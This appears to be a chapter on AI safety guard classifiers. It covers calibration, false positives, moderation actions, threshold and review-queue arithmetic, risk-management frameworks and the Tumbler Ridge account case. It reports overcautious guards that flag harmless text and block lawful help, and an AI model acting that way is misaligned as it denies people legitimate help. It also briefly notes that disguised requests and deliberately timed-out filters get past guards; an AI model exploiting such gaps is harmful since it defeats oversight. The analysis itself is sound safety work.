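The most common measure of poor calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), which compares a classifier's confidence with how often it is right. To calculate it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and weight the gaps by the number of predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n is the number of predictions and n_b is the number in bin b. For a guard model, confidence usually means the probability it assigns to its own verdict, so a message with a 0.1 probability of being unsafe counts as a "safe" verdict with 0.9 confidence.

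Suppose a guard classifies 100 messages. For 60 of them, its average confidence is 0.95, but only 48 verdicts (80%) are right. For the other 40, its average confidence is 0.70 and 26 verdicts (65%) are right.

ECE = 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.65 − 0.70| = 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11

The guard's confidence is off by 11 percentage points on average, and in this case it is always too high.

In 2024, Liu and colleagues used expected calibration error (ECE) to test nine open guard models on twelve benchmarks. Even the lowest average errors were high, at 14.4% for user prompts and 11.4% for answers. Several models, including two versions of Meta's Llama Guard, assigned more than 90% confidence to most of their verdicts but were wrong more often than that implied.

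The results also varied widely from test to test. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on one set of prompts and 68.1% on another. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards, WildGuard was usually right, with an F1 of 92.8%, but its confidence was a poor guide to when it was wrong, with an ECE of 34.9%.

A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides both raw scores by a number T before turning them into a probability. If the gap between the raw scores is 4, the usual formula gives 0.98. With T set to 2, the gap shrinks to 2 and the probability to 0.88. The more likely verdict stays the same, so accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 doesn't change. But an operator with a threshold of 0.9 would stop acting on this message unless it lowered the threshold.

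Liu and colleagues chose T on one small benchmark and applied it to the others, which helped only a little. For the original Llama Guard, the average ECE on prompts fell from 28.5% to 26.3%. Another method, which corrects for the model's response to a blank input, often worked better on prompts but made some results on answers much worse.

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports the same overconfidence in two newer models, Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. Temperature scaling reduced the overconfidence, with better results than in earlier work. Training the models to give the same verdict when someone rewords a message also reduced it.

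In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose language models and four dedicated guards on about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks. All six general-purpose models were overconfident, but temperature scaling cut their ECE to between about a third and a sixth of its original value. One likely reason for the larger gains is that Hu chose T on half of the items and tested it on the other half, which came from the same sources. An operator could likewise choose and test T on labelled messages from its own service.

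The four guards were better calibrated than the general-purpose models, with an average ECE of 0.13 compared with 0.205. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.0875 for a newer model, LLaDA-Guard. In the same tests, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best classifiers but their confidence scores were less reliable, so a high F1 doesn't guarantee good calibration.

A well-calibrated classifier can still miss many violations. If 0.1% of messages violate the policy, a program that labels every message safe with 99.9% confidence has an ECE of 0 but catches no violations. Hu found a less extreme case in OLMo-2-7B, which had almost the lowest ECE of the six general-purpose models but missed 54% of harmful items.

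A classifier that is calibrated on a benchmark may also be miscalibrated on live traffic. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the messages are violations, and it gives a message a score of 0.9. The odds of a violation are 9 to 1. If only one message in 1,000 is a violation in the live service, and the messages are otherwise similar, the same score corresponds to odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%.

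### Languages and harmless text

Average accuracy can hide very poor results for some users. The Qwen team tested several guards on RTP-LX, a set of prompts in about 40 languages. WildGuard had an F1 of 93.9% in English and 17.3% in Arabic. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard's largest model scored 92.1% in English, 88.4% in Arabic and 75.3% in Indonesian, but in loose mode its Arabic score was only 43.5%. F1 alone doesn't show whether Arabic speakers would get too many flags or too few.

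*UbuntuGuard* (2026), which tests guards on African languages, also found the highest scores in English and warns that English tests overstate performance in other languages. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, but used general knowledge questions, which it says don't directly assess how well the model classifies content.

Harmless text about a sensitive subject is another common source of errors. Two general-purpose models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, flagged one of Hu's examples, in which the writer says that coming out to their parents was hard but freeing. Across the seven benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items. OLMo-2-7B made the opposite mistake and passed a statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools.

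OpenAI tried to reduce this kind of bias in an earlier moderation model by using templates such as "[subject] is selfish". It replaced "[subject]" with a demographic group to make a hateful example, or with an object such as a black blanket to make a harmless one. Adding 69,000 artificial examples raised the area under the precision-recall curve for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. OpenAI reported that the bias fell only to some degree.

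The same guard can appear too strict in one test and too lenient in another. *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guards, found that the ShieldGemma models flagged harmless content far more often than they missed harmful content. Hu found that ShieldGemma raised relatively few false alarms but missed 50.2% of harmful items. Both results could be right, since the two studies used different material and ShieldGemma's own policy covers only four types of harm.

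The false-positive rate also depends on which harmless messages are tested. HaloGuard's smaller model had a rate of 4.3% on benchmarks that include many difficult borderline prompts. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives Llama Guard 3 an average rate of 0.06% on five sets of ordinary, supposedly harmless queries.

At the second figure, Llama Guard 3 would raise about 6,000 false alarms in the 10-million-message example. Hu found that it missed 34.5% of harmful items, so it would catch about 6,550 of the 10,000 violations. Its precision would then be about 52% instead of 8%. This is a rough estimate because the two rates come from different tests.

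Wrong labels become a serious problem when error rates are this low. *SingProbe Technical Report* warns that the sets labeled harmless may contain a few harmful items, in which case some of the "false" positives were correct. Astroware AI reviewed HaloGuard's apparent misses and concluded that most were mistakes in the benchmark labels. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but it could be right. An operator can find out only by having people read the disputed messages.

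Recall falls when users disguise their requests. In *TRACE*, two leading guards had F1 scores below 40% on chatbots' reasoning and final answers when the original requests were disguised. Recall measured on ordinary messages therefore probably overstates recall for users who are trying to avoid detection.

### Does the score measure the harm it is named after?

A classifier can reproduce its labels well and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a measure captures the concept it is supposed to represent. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) suggests several checks, including whether the measure accidentally captures a different concept.

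Liu and colleagues found an example of this in Llama Guard 3 when they asked it to classify blank answers, which can't contain anything harmful. It gave the blank answers an average probability of being safe of 62.9% after safe questions but only 16.4% after unsafe ones, so its score for an answer depended partly on the question. An operator that used such scores to count harmful answers would also count some harmless answers to harmful questions.

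Scores for different harm categories can also overlap so much that they barely distinguish one harm from another. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) examines this in chatbot benchmarks. If benchmarks measure adult content specifically, different benchmarks should rank models on adult content more similarly than a single benchmark ranks them on different harms. The two correlations were nearly identical, at 0.849 and 0.843. The analysis is exploratory, but it suggests that a good adult-content score on one benchmark may mostly reflect a model's general caution.

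The labels depend on who gives them. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), people rated the harmfulness of images paired with prompts from 0 to 4. Women gave an average of 1.08 and men 0.85, while Black raters gave 1.2 and white raters 0.77. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared labels from members of the group that a text was about with labels from outsiders. In texts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people, outsiders more often saw harm that group members didn't, but in texts about Asian people, they more often missed harm that group members saw. Adjusting outsiders' labels in one direction therefore wouldn't work for every group.

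If a company keeps only the majority label, a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote look the same in the training data. Even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.9 then means a 90% chance that most of these particular raters would object.

Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label, which seems to address this, records disagreement between models rather than directly between people. The Qwen team trained stricter and looser models on one half of the data, had them label the other half, and called an example controversial if the models disagreed. If the original raters all shared a blind spot, a message might never receive the label even though many users would object to it.

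Other harms appear only across several messages. Someone might ask a chatbot where a named person works, when that office closes and which streets lead to the nearest station. Each question is ordinary, but together the answers could help a stalker. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) calls this conversational risk accumulation, where every message can score below the threshold while the conversation as a whole becomes dangerous.

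The same problem arises in conversations about mental health. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) notes that many evaluations still use a single message with a clear safety concern, although risk may become apparent only from several signs together. A classifier could do very well on such an evaluation and still miss a person who reveals their situation gradually.

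*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) looks for chatbot behaviours that might contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to have emotions or encouraging attachment. After one of these behaviours appeared, it was about 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to appear in the next response. One detection doesn't establish psychological harm, but a series of them might be a good reason for someone to read the conversation.

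If an operator flags every conversation that contains a flagged message, longer conversations are more likely to be flagged by mistake. With a 1% false-positive rate per message and independent errors, a harmless conversation of 20 messages has an 18% chance of at least one false flag. Scoring the conversation as a whole could avoid this, but it requires its own labels and tests. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), a safety system and human annotators agreed almost perfectly on whether a conversation contained risk, but less well on which message first showed it. The system's recall would therefore be higher if measured per conversation than per message.

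### When an upgrade changes the scores

A classifier's scores for the same text can change from one version to the next. Liu and colleagues gave three versions of Llama Guard a prompt containing only a space. The first version assigned it a 24.5% probability of being unsafe, the second 1.1% and the third 9.5%. An operator with a threshold of 20% would have flagged the blank prompt only with the first version.

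Small decisions during training can move borderline messages across the threshold. The Qwen team found that doubling the proportion of safe examples made its classifier more permissive, but elsewhere it describes the models trained on extra safe examples as the stricter ones. The mix of examples evidently matters, though the direction of its effect is unclear.

The instructions given to a general-purpose model also affect which errors it makes. Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in tests of four models on three benchmarks. In four of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, the swap reversed which type of error the model leaned towards. An operator could cause a similar shift by tidying up the instructions, without installing a new classifier.

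Replacing the chatbot can also affect the calibration of a guard that hasn't changed. In the 2024 study, the original Llama Guard had an ECE of 10.5% on answers from Llama 2 and 49.4% on answers from another model, Solar. The developers had trained it on answers from Llama models, which may explain the difference. Operators should therefore recheck the guard's calibration when they replace the chatbot.

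Upgrading a classifier can greatly change the figures that managers see. Suppose a new classifier cuts the false-positive rate in the 10-million-message example from 1% to 0.5% and still catches 90% of violations. Flags fall 46%, from 108,900 to 58,950, although users sent the same 10,000 violating messages and the new classifier missed as many of them as the old one.

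## Turning a score into a moderation action

A flag has no effect on a user until the operator acts on it, and blocking the message is only one way to act. The main actions, from the mildest consequence for the user to the gravest, are:

1. Annotate the message. The operator stores the score and lets the message through. AWS notes that Bedrock's match scores block nothing by themselves, so this is all that happens until a developer's program applies a threshold.
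2. Warn the user. Anthropic sends warnings to users whose prompts it believes violate its usage policy.
3. Show crisis resources. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), ChatGPT gives people in distress details of local crisis services and, in the most serious cases, directs them to emergency help.
4. Block one answer. Azure's filter does this automatically.
5. End the chat. In 2025 Anthropic gave two Claude models the ability to close a conversation as a last resort when a user persists with abuse. The user can start a new chat immediately.
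6. Restrict a feature. OpenAI can stop a user from sharing particular content without closing the account.
7. Suspend the account. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced 24-hour pauses for some ChatGPT users.
8. Ban the user. Anthropic (2025) reports about 690,000 banned accounts in the first half of that year.
9. Refer the user to an authority. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes the company's reports to police and other agencies about possible violence.

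The order is approximate, and operators often take several steps at once. ChatGPT already blocked requests from people looking for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), for example. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), it now also shows a warning that explains the consequences and points to help, while OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours. Specialist support stays available during the pause. Repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions, and eventually to a closed account or a report to the authorities.

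This looks milder than the company's earlier policy. OpenAI said in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) that it reported all uploads and requests for CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US non-profit, and immediately banned the accounts. Presumably the new warnings cover vaguer attempts to find material, and uploads still lead to a ban. If so, an ambiguous search could lead to either a warning or a ban, depending on where OpenAI draws the line.

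The last action on the list, referral to law enforcement, can lead to detention, which an appeal cannot undo if the referral was a mistake. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his young son. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil, where the authorities held the man for 54 days. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that investigators received only his half of the conversation.

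### Where to put the threshold

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let F be the loss from blocking a harmless message, M the loss from missing a violating one, and p the probability that a message violates the policy. F and M can be in any unit, as long as they share it.

Blocking is a mistake only if the message is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Allowing the message is a mistake only if it violates the policy, so its expected cost is p × M. Blocking is therefore cheaper when:

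p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a violation is 20 times as bad as blocking a harmless message, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.05. Of every 20 messages that score 0.05, 19 are harmless, but the rule still blocks all 20 because missing the one violation would be worse than wrongly blocking the other 19.

The rule also lets us infer from a threshold how a developer weighs the two mistakes. A developer who sets a threshold of 0.5 is treating a wrongful block and a miss as equally bad, while one who chooses 0.7 is treating a wrongful block as more than twice as bad as a miss, perhaps without realising it.

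Different actions need different thresholds, since a wrongful ban harms the user far more than a wrongful block. If F rises to 60 for a ban and M stays at 20, the threshold becomes 0.75. M should include only the harm the action would prevent. If half the people who ask how to shoplift would find the method elsewhere, blocking prevents only half the harm, so M falls from 20 to 10 and the threshold for a block rises from 0.05 to about 0.09.

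The rule requires a calibrated probability, so an operator can't use Bedrock's match scores or Microsoft's severity grades directly. The operator could have people label a sample of messages at each level and use the share of violations at that level as p.

Severity is more useful for estimating M. The insult with a probability of 0.9 and the possible bomb threat with a probability of 0.2 got the same score when we combined probability and severity. Suppose a wrongful block does 1 unit of harm, missing an insult does 0.05 and missing a bomb threat does 20. The threshold is then about 0.95 for the insult, so the system allows it, and about 0.05 for the threat, so the system acts on it.

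### When to ask a person

An operator can also send a message to a human reviewer, at a cost of r. If reviewers are always right, r is the whole cost of review, whatever the message contains. Allowing the message is cheaper than review when p × M < r, and blocking it is cheaper when (1 − p) × F < r. This gives two thresholds:

- allow if p < r / M
- block if p > 1 − r / F

With M = 20, F = 1 and r = 0.2, the system should allow messages scoring below 0.01, block those scoring above 0.8 and send the rest to a reviewer.

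| Probability of a violation | Cost of allowing | Cost of blocking | Cost of review | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.20 | Allow |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.20 | Review |
| 0.62 | 12.40 | 0.38 | 0.20 | Review |
| 0.90 | 18.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Block |

Our shoplifting question, with a score of 0.62, would go to a reviewer. If review cost more than about 0.95, no message would be worth reviewing, and the system would go back to a single threshold.

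Even flags from a specialised classifier can warrant review. When fal tested OpenAI's new CSAM image classifier, fal's reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, according to Newsroom America. At another company, invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban, so automatically banning every flagged user would have banned four times as many.

A better classifier can also reduce the number of images reviewers have to check. OpenAI estimated that the new tool would flag 48% fewer images than its existing one and find roughly the same number of abusive ones, so each flag would be about twice as likely to be right.

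Reviewers do make mistakes, of course. Suppose they miss 10% of violations and wrongly block 10% of harmless messages. The expected cost of review becomes:

0.2 + (p × 0.1 × 20) + ((1 − p) × 0.1 × 1) = 0.3 + 1.9p

Review is now the best choice only between about 0.017 and 0.24, instead of between 0.01 and 0.8. The system should block the shoplifting question automatically, because a reviewer's occasional miss is so much worse than a wrongful block. The 10% figure may be optimistic for this question, since the reviewer may see only the words the classifier saw.

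Poor calibration can do even more damage. As we saw, where violations are rare, a message that scores 0.9 can have only a 0.9% probability of being a violation. The three-way rule would still block it automatically, even though allowing it without review has the lowest expected loss at that probability.

### Evidence from a whole account

A ban affects everything a person does with a service, so one doubtful message is rarely enough to justify it. Suppose one user in 1,000 keeps asking for forbidden help, and a classifier flags 90% of that user's messages and 1% of everyone else's. An operator checks one message from an account, and the classifier flags it. Before the check, the odds that the user was abusive were 1 to 999. The flag multiplies those odds by 90, which raises the probability to about 8%. If the classifier flags a second message, and its errors are independent, the probability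 rises to 89%.

But the operator also has to know how many messages the classifier checked. Two flags in two messages are strong evidence, whereas an ordinary user who sent 1,000 messages would get about ten flags by chance.

Even a much better classifier would eventually get harmless users banned. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless messages in a year has about an 8% chance of at least three false flags. An operator that banned people after three flags would wrongly ban about 80,000 of every million such users. Requiring all three flags to fall in the same calendar month would cut the chance to about 0.1% over the year, if the user sent messages at a steady pace.

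This estimate also assumes that errors are independent, but real errors tend to cluster. A crime novelist may be falsely flagged for the same reason in every chapter. Ten flags on one manuscript are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, and a monthly limit won't protect the novelist, so someone has to read the messages.

In its 2024 report under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI describes an automated system that tracks each account's violations, sends warnings and may close the account after repeated misuse. People typically review the individual violations that could lead to a closure. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that reviewers also look at the surrounding conversation and at behaviour over time. In October 2026 the company announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence. The company may pause an account after several such chats, according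 to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

Accounts that serve many people are harder to judge. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on violations across the whole account, so a few abusive users can trigger a warning for an entire app. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* tells developers to send a stable, disguised identifier for each user, so that misuse is easier to trace to one person and the whole organisation is less likely to lose access.

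In *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user suspects they were banned because of a bot they had built to moderate a chat group. This is unverified but plausible, since a bot has to process abusive messages before it can remove them. In *My account was permanently deactivated after a single blocked search*, another user reports searching for a film about a notorious criminal case and losing an account that also owned a workspace used by colleagues. If the report is accurate, one ambiguous query may have disrupted the work of several people who weren't involved.

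One message can still be enough when the evidence is strong. OpenAI closes accounts after a first offence of uploading CSAM, and it relies on much better evidence than a score of 0.9 for a sentence. It compares uploads with a database of digital fingerprints of known images, and a person reviews any new material that a classifier finds.

### When the classifier is slow or unavailable

If the classifier returns no score, the system has to either let the message through (fail open) or withhold it (fail closed). Azure's filter fails open by default. OpenAI leaves the choice to developers who request moderation scores along with an answer, and the model writes its answer even if the moderation step fails. OpenAI's sample programs in Python, JavaScript and Java check for a moderation error and stop, which amounts to failing closed. The Ruby samples only print the result, so developers who start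 from them would have to add the check.

The threshold rule can also help when there is no score. The best estimate of p is then the prevalence, the share of all messages that violate the policy. In our 10-million-message example, prevalence was 0.1%, so failing closed does less harm than failing open only if a miss is more than 999 times as harmful as a wrongful block.

Suppose an outage affects 100,000 of those messages, and a miss is 20 times as harmful as a wrongful block. Failing open lets through about 100 violating messages, which is as harmful as 2,000 wrongful blocks, while failing closed wrongly blocks about 99,900 harmless messages.

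For insults, failing open is easily the better choice. But missing one request for instructions on making a biological weapon could do far more harm than wrongly blocking 999 messages, so an operator might reasonably fail closed for that category alone. That requires a separate check, or at least a cruder backup, to recognise messages about weapons while the main classifier is down.

Prevalence may also rise during an outage. If people learn that the filter is down, or discover how to make it time out, those whose requests it would catch have a reason to send them then. But a long outage also makes failing closed worse for users, because they can't get around a missing classifier by rephrasing their questions.

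When a classifier is slow, waiting for every score delays all users. If the system sets a time limit instead, it must either deliver or withhold messages that haven't been scored in time. If long messages take longer to check, a system that fails open, delivering messages without a score, will leave long messages unchecked most often.

An operator can avoid some of these problems by delaying only what it can't undo. OpenAI advises developers to review the moderation results before showing an answer or taking further action. During a classifier outage, for example, an AI agent could draft an email but wait to send it until the classifier recovers. The operator can also store unchecked messages and score them later, which won't withdraw a harmful answer but may show that an account needs attention.

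### When a partial answer is better than a block

The main objection to strict thresholds is that they deny people lawful, useful or even urgent help. A parent might type, "My toddler has swallowed some of my sleeping pills. How many are dangerous?" A classifier could easily misclassify this as a question about suicide. Blocking it might delay treatment, so F could equal or exceed M, and the right threshold would then be 0.5 or higher. An operator that estimated F from ordinary complaints would probably set F much too low, because a parent dealing with an emergency is unlikely to write one.

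OpenAI's recent limits on violent content have a similar drawback. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks regardless of the user's age or reason for asking, even if the information is available elsewhere online. A historian or someone planning school security may lose useful detail, while a determined attacker can look elsewhere. But ChatGPT will still discuss the attacks, so the historian loses much less than with a complete block.

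The usual reply to the objection is that operators have better options than a full answer or none. Suppose a partial answer costs a harmless user 0.2 and prevents 90% of the harm from a violating request. With F = 1 and M = 20, its expected cost is:

(1 − p) × 0.2 + p × 2

A partial answer has a lower expected loss than a full answer when p is above about 0.011, and a lower expected loss than a block when p is below about 0.29. At p = 0.05, roughly the threshold for blocking in the simple rule, the expected loss is 0.29 for a partial answer and about 1 for a block or a full answer. Graded responses are most useful for the doubtful messages that a strict threshold would block. The parent could get the number of a poison centre and advice to call at once, without a list of dangerous doses.

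This works only if the model handles the conversation well. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. OpenAI judged the responses by its own standard, and the figure doesn't show how many people went on to get help. Operators can also alert another person. If OpenAI's system and its reviewers detect signs of acute distress in a teenager's chats, the company may notify parents who have linked their accounts to the teenager's, but it doesn't let them read the conversations.

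Graded answers are not appropriate for some requests. For example, no partial version of CSAM is acceptable, so OpenAI blocks the content and applies its graded steps to the account instead.

Companies also disagree about when a chatbot should end a chat. Anthropic tells Claude not to end one if the user may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, whereas OpenAI plans to end some chats because the user seems fixated on harming someone. The two policies could apply to the same person at different stages. Ending the chat might help if it is reinforcing the fixation, but if the person is close to acting, it could end the only conversation in which they are encouraged to get help.

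## Ranking moderation actions as risk treatments

When an operator decides whether to end a chat with someone who may hurt others, it is making a decision about one person. It must also decide what to do about all the similar chats it will handle next year. Risk management frameworks deal mainly with that larger decision, and a long list of blocks and bans can make it look as though the operator has already made it.

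### What counts as a treatment

NIST describes risk treatment as plans to respond to, recover from and communicate about incidents or events. ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general risk management standard, describes it as choosing and carrying out ways of addressing a risk. In the 2018 edition, the organisation then checks whether the treatment worked and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the organisation repeats the cycle.

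Three of the numbered outcomes under Manage in NIST's framework directly concern risk treatment. Under MANAGE 1.2, an organisation ranks the treatment of its documented risks by "impact, likelihood, and available resources or methods". Under MANAGE 1.3, it plans and documents a response to each high-priority risk, which can include mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. Under MANAGE 1.4, it documents the remaining (residual) risk.

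Suppose our chatbot's operator wants to treat the risk that the chatbot gives advice to shoplifters. It could mitigate the risk with a filter, or avoid it by declining every question about shop security, which would also turn away shop managers. It could accept the risk because thieves can find the same advice elsewhere. Or it could transfer part of the risk to an insurer, or by contract to a business that builds the chatbot into its own app, though this would only change who pays and wouldn't prevent the shop from losing stock.

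ISO 31000 lists more options. It splits mitigation into removing the source of a risk, making the risk less likely and reducing its consequences. It also includes taking more risk to pursue an opportunity, so an operator that loosens its filter to let psychiatrists transcribe their sessions is also treating risk.

ISO defines residual risk as whatever remains after treatment. NIST defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks", which an operator could read as leaving out any risk that already has a filter. ISO's definition is more useful because it includes the violations a filter misses, which a manager needs to know about. In our 10-million-message example, the filter missed 1,000 of the 10,000 violations.

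MANAGE 1.4 also mentions only risks to end users and to organisations that acquire an AI system, which leaves out the shopkeeper. NIST includes harm to communities and society elsewhere in the framework, so an operator should count the shopkeeper's losses too.

### Cases and risks

Installing a filter, changing its threshold or withdrawing a feature treats a risk because it affects future messages, whereas blocking one message deals with a single case. OpenAI announced measures of both kinds in October 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, ChatGPT will stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even if they show no sign of violent intent, which treats a risk across a whole group of users. Ending a chat because one person seems fixated on violence deals with a single case.

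One could object that every moderation action is a small risk treatment. A block makes one harmful event less likely, a ban removes a source of harm, and thousands of small reductions add up.

In the 10-million-message example, the filter blocks 9,000 violating messages and misses 1,000. If users behave the same way next month, it will again block about 9,000 and miss about 1,000, so this month's blocks leave next month's residual risk unchanged. The operator reduced the risk once, when it installed the filter. If the operator counted every block as a treatment, it would appear to treat more risk whenever users sent more harmful messages.

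The objection is right about the rare cases in which one person could do enormous harm. Someone who may be planning a mass shooting poses a risk with its own likelihood and consequences, and the operator can respond in several ways. Some danger will probably remain after any of them, and someone should record it, though doing so would make no sense after blocking an insult.

Ordinary cases should still lead to a treatment when many of them have the same cause. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 300 questions a month from pharmacists about dangerous doses, and a reviewer spends two minutes releasing each one, for a total of 10 hours a month. If a separate policy for pharmacies took 60 hours of work and prevented nearly all of these blocks, it would save that much reviewer time in about six months, not counting the time it saved pharmacists.

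The operator can set a trigger in advance so that an investigation doesn't depend on somebody noticing the pattern. If reviewers usually overturn 20 blocks a week in some category, chance will typically move the number up or down by four or five, roughly the square root of 20. A week with 34 or more would be about three times that far above the average, which is reason to look for a cause. MANAGE 4.1 covers monitoring plans that capture appeals, overrides and users' comments, where most of these reversals would turn up.

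This kind of trigger is unsuitable for the most serious cases. If one banned user opens a new account and resumes planning an attack, the operator shouldn't wait for 33 more before improving how it detects returning users.

### A queue with room for 300 items

NIST's MANAGE 1.2 is about prioritizing risks, but operators also have to prioritize cases because they usually have more flagged items than reviewers can read. For example, a team might have 800 items in its queue and be able to review only 300 of them today. The harm figures are in arbitrary units.

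| Items | Number | Probability of a violation | Harm if real | Expected harm per item | Expected harm of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely insults | 200 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 160 |
| Middling cases | 500 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1,250 |
| Possible threats | 100 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |

If the team started with the highest probabilities, it would read all 200 insults, 100 of the middling cases and none of the threats. The cases it read would carry a total expected harm of 160 + 250 = 410.

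If the team instead ranks items by probability times harm, it reads all 100 threats and 200 middling cases, which cover an expected harm of 1,000 + 500 = 1,500.

Ranking by probability is worse than not ranking. A team that drew 300 items at random would reach three-eighths of the total expected harm of 2,410, or about 904.

Yet ranking by probability, the worse method, would look better to a manager who counted confirmed violations. It would find about 210, or 70% of the items reviewed. Ranking by expected harm would find about 110, or 37%, and 90 of the 100 suspected threats would be false alarms. An operator that rewards its review team for a high share of confirmed violations therefore encourages it to skip suspected threats.

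Even the better ranking leaves 910 units of expected harm unreviewed, in 300 middling cases and 200 insults. This harm counts as residual risk, as do the violations the classifier never flagged. Reviewing another 100 items would cover another 250 units, so a manager can compare the cost of the extra reviewers with the cost of a treatment that reduces the number of middling cases.

In this queue, ranking by severity alone would give the same result as ranking by expected harm. The results would differ if only one threat in 100 were real, because each threat would then carry an expected harm of 1, less than that of a middling case. A team that still read the threats first would reach 600 units, while one that read only middling cases would reach 750.

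### Urgency, time and doubtful weights

A reviewer may also recognise a real threat but be unable to stop it. If review prevented only half the harm from real threats, reviewing one would be worth 5 units instead of 10. That is still twice the value of reviewing a middling case, even if review prevented all the harm from middling cases.

Urgency matters most for the order in which reviewers read items. Suppose one user asks at noon how to hurt someone they are meeting at six, and another describes a vague plan for next summer. Even if both messages have the same expected harm, reviewers have to read the noon message first, because reading it tomorrow would be useless. The other can wait, but if 800 new items arrive every day, more urgent ones may keep being reviewed ahead of it until summer. A review deadline for each serious item would prevent this.

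The ranking changes again if some items take longer to read. Suppose the team has 600 minutes, and an insult takes one minute, a middling case two, and a threat ten because the reviewer has to read the whole conversation. Expected harm per minute is then 0.8 for insults, 1.25 for middling cases and 1 for threats. If reviewers had to read every item they opened in full, the best plan would be to read 300 middling cases, covering 750 units of expected harm, and ignore the threats.

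A quick first look would solve most of this problem. Suppose reviewers could spend two minutes on each threat and dismiss 80 of the 90 harmless ones without dismissing any real ones. Only 20 threats would then need the full ten minutes. The threats would take 400 minutes in total, leaving 200 minutes, enough for 100 middling cases. The team would reach 1,250 units in the same working day.

OpenAI described a similar arrangement in April 2026. Its reviewers can dismiss a flagged case, act on a violation or pass it on. Only a limited number of cases go on to an in-depth investigation, in which staff use structured criteria to assess the overall risk.

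The harm weights are guesses, but they don't need to be exact. At a probability of 0.1, a threat outranks a middling case as long as its weight is above 25. The probability has the same margin, since at a weight of 100 any probability above 0.025 is enough.

A badly calibrated classifier can be wrong by much more than that, so the operator should have people label a sample of possible threats. If they find no real threats among 50, the true share could still be nearly 6%. Lowering that upper limit to 2.5% would take a sample of about 120 with no real threats.

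When the weight is uncertain, the operator should use its average rather than its most likely value. Suppose reviewers think that one kind of threat, if real, has a 90% chance of doing 20 units of harm and a 10% chance of doing 1,000. The most likely weight is 20, which gives a threat with a 0.1 probability of being real an expected harm of 2 and ranks it below the middling cases. The average weight is 118, which gives the same threat an expected harm of 11.8 and ranks it first.

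This reasoning can be taken too far, since anyone can move a favourite category to the front of the queue by imagining a large enough catastrophe. One safeguard is to fill 30 of the 300 places at random from the items that would otherwise go unread. In our queue, this would give up only about 19 of the 1,500 units, and the operator would learn whether the low-ranked items were as harmless as their scores suggested.

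### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system detected a ChatGPT account whose owner lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to the Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026), OpenAI identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities" and considered referring it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). It banned the account but didn't tell the police.

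On 10 February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* lists the victims as the shooter's mother and half-brother, who died at home, and five students and an educator at the local secondary school. The shooter was then found dead. OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the attack.

About a dozen OpenAI employees had reviewed the flagged conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence. According to The Next Web (2026), which credits The Wall Street Journal with first reporting the internal debate, some saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others" and recommended contacting the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

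O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. The reviewers had to decide whether the user had violated the usage policy and whether the account warranted a referral. On the referral, the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

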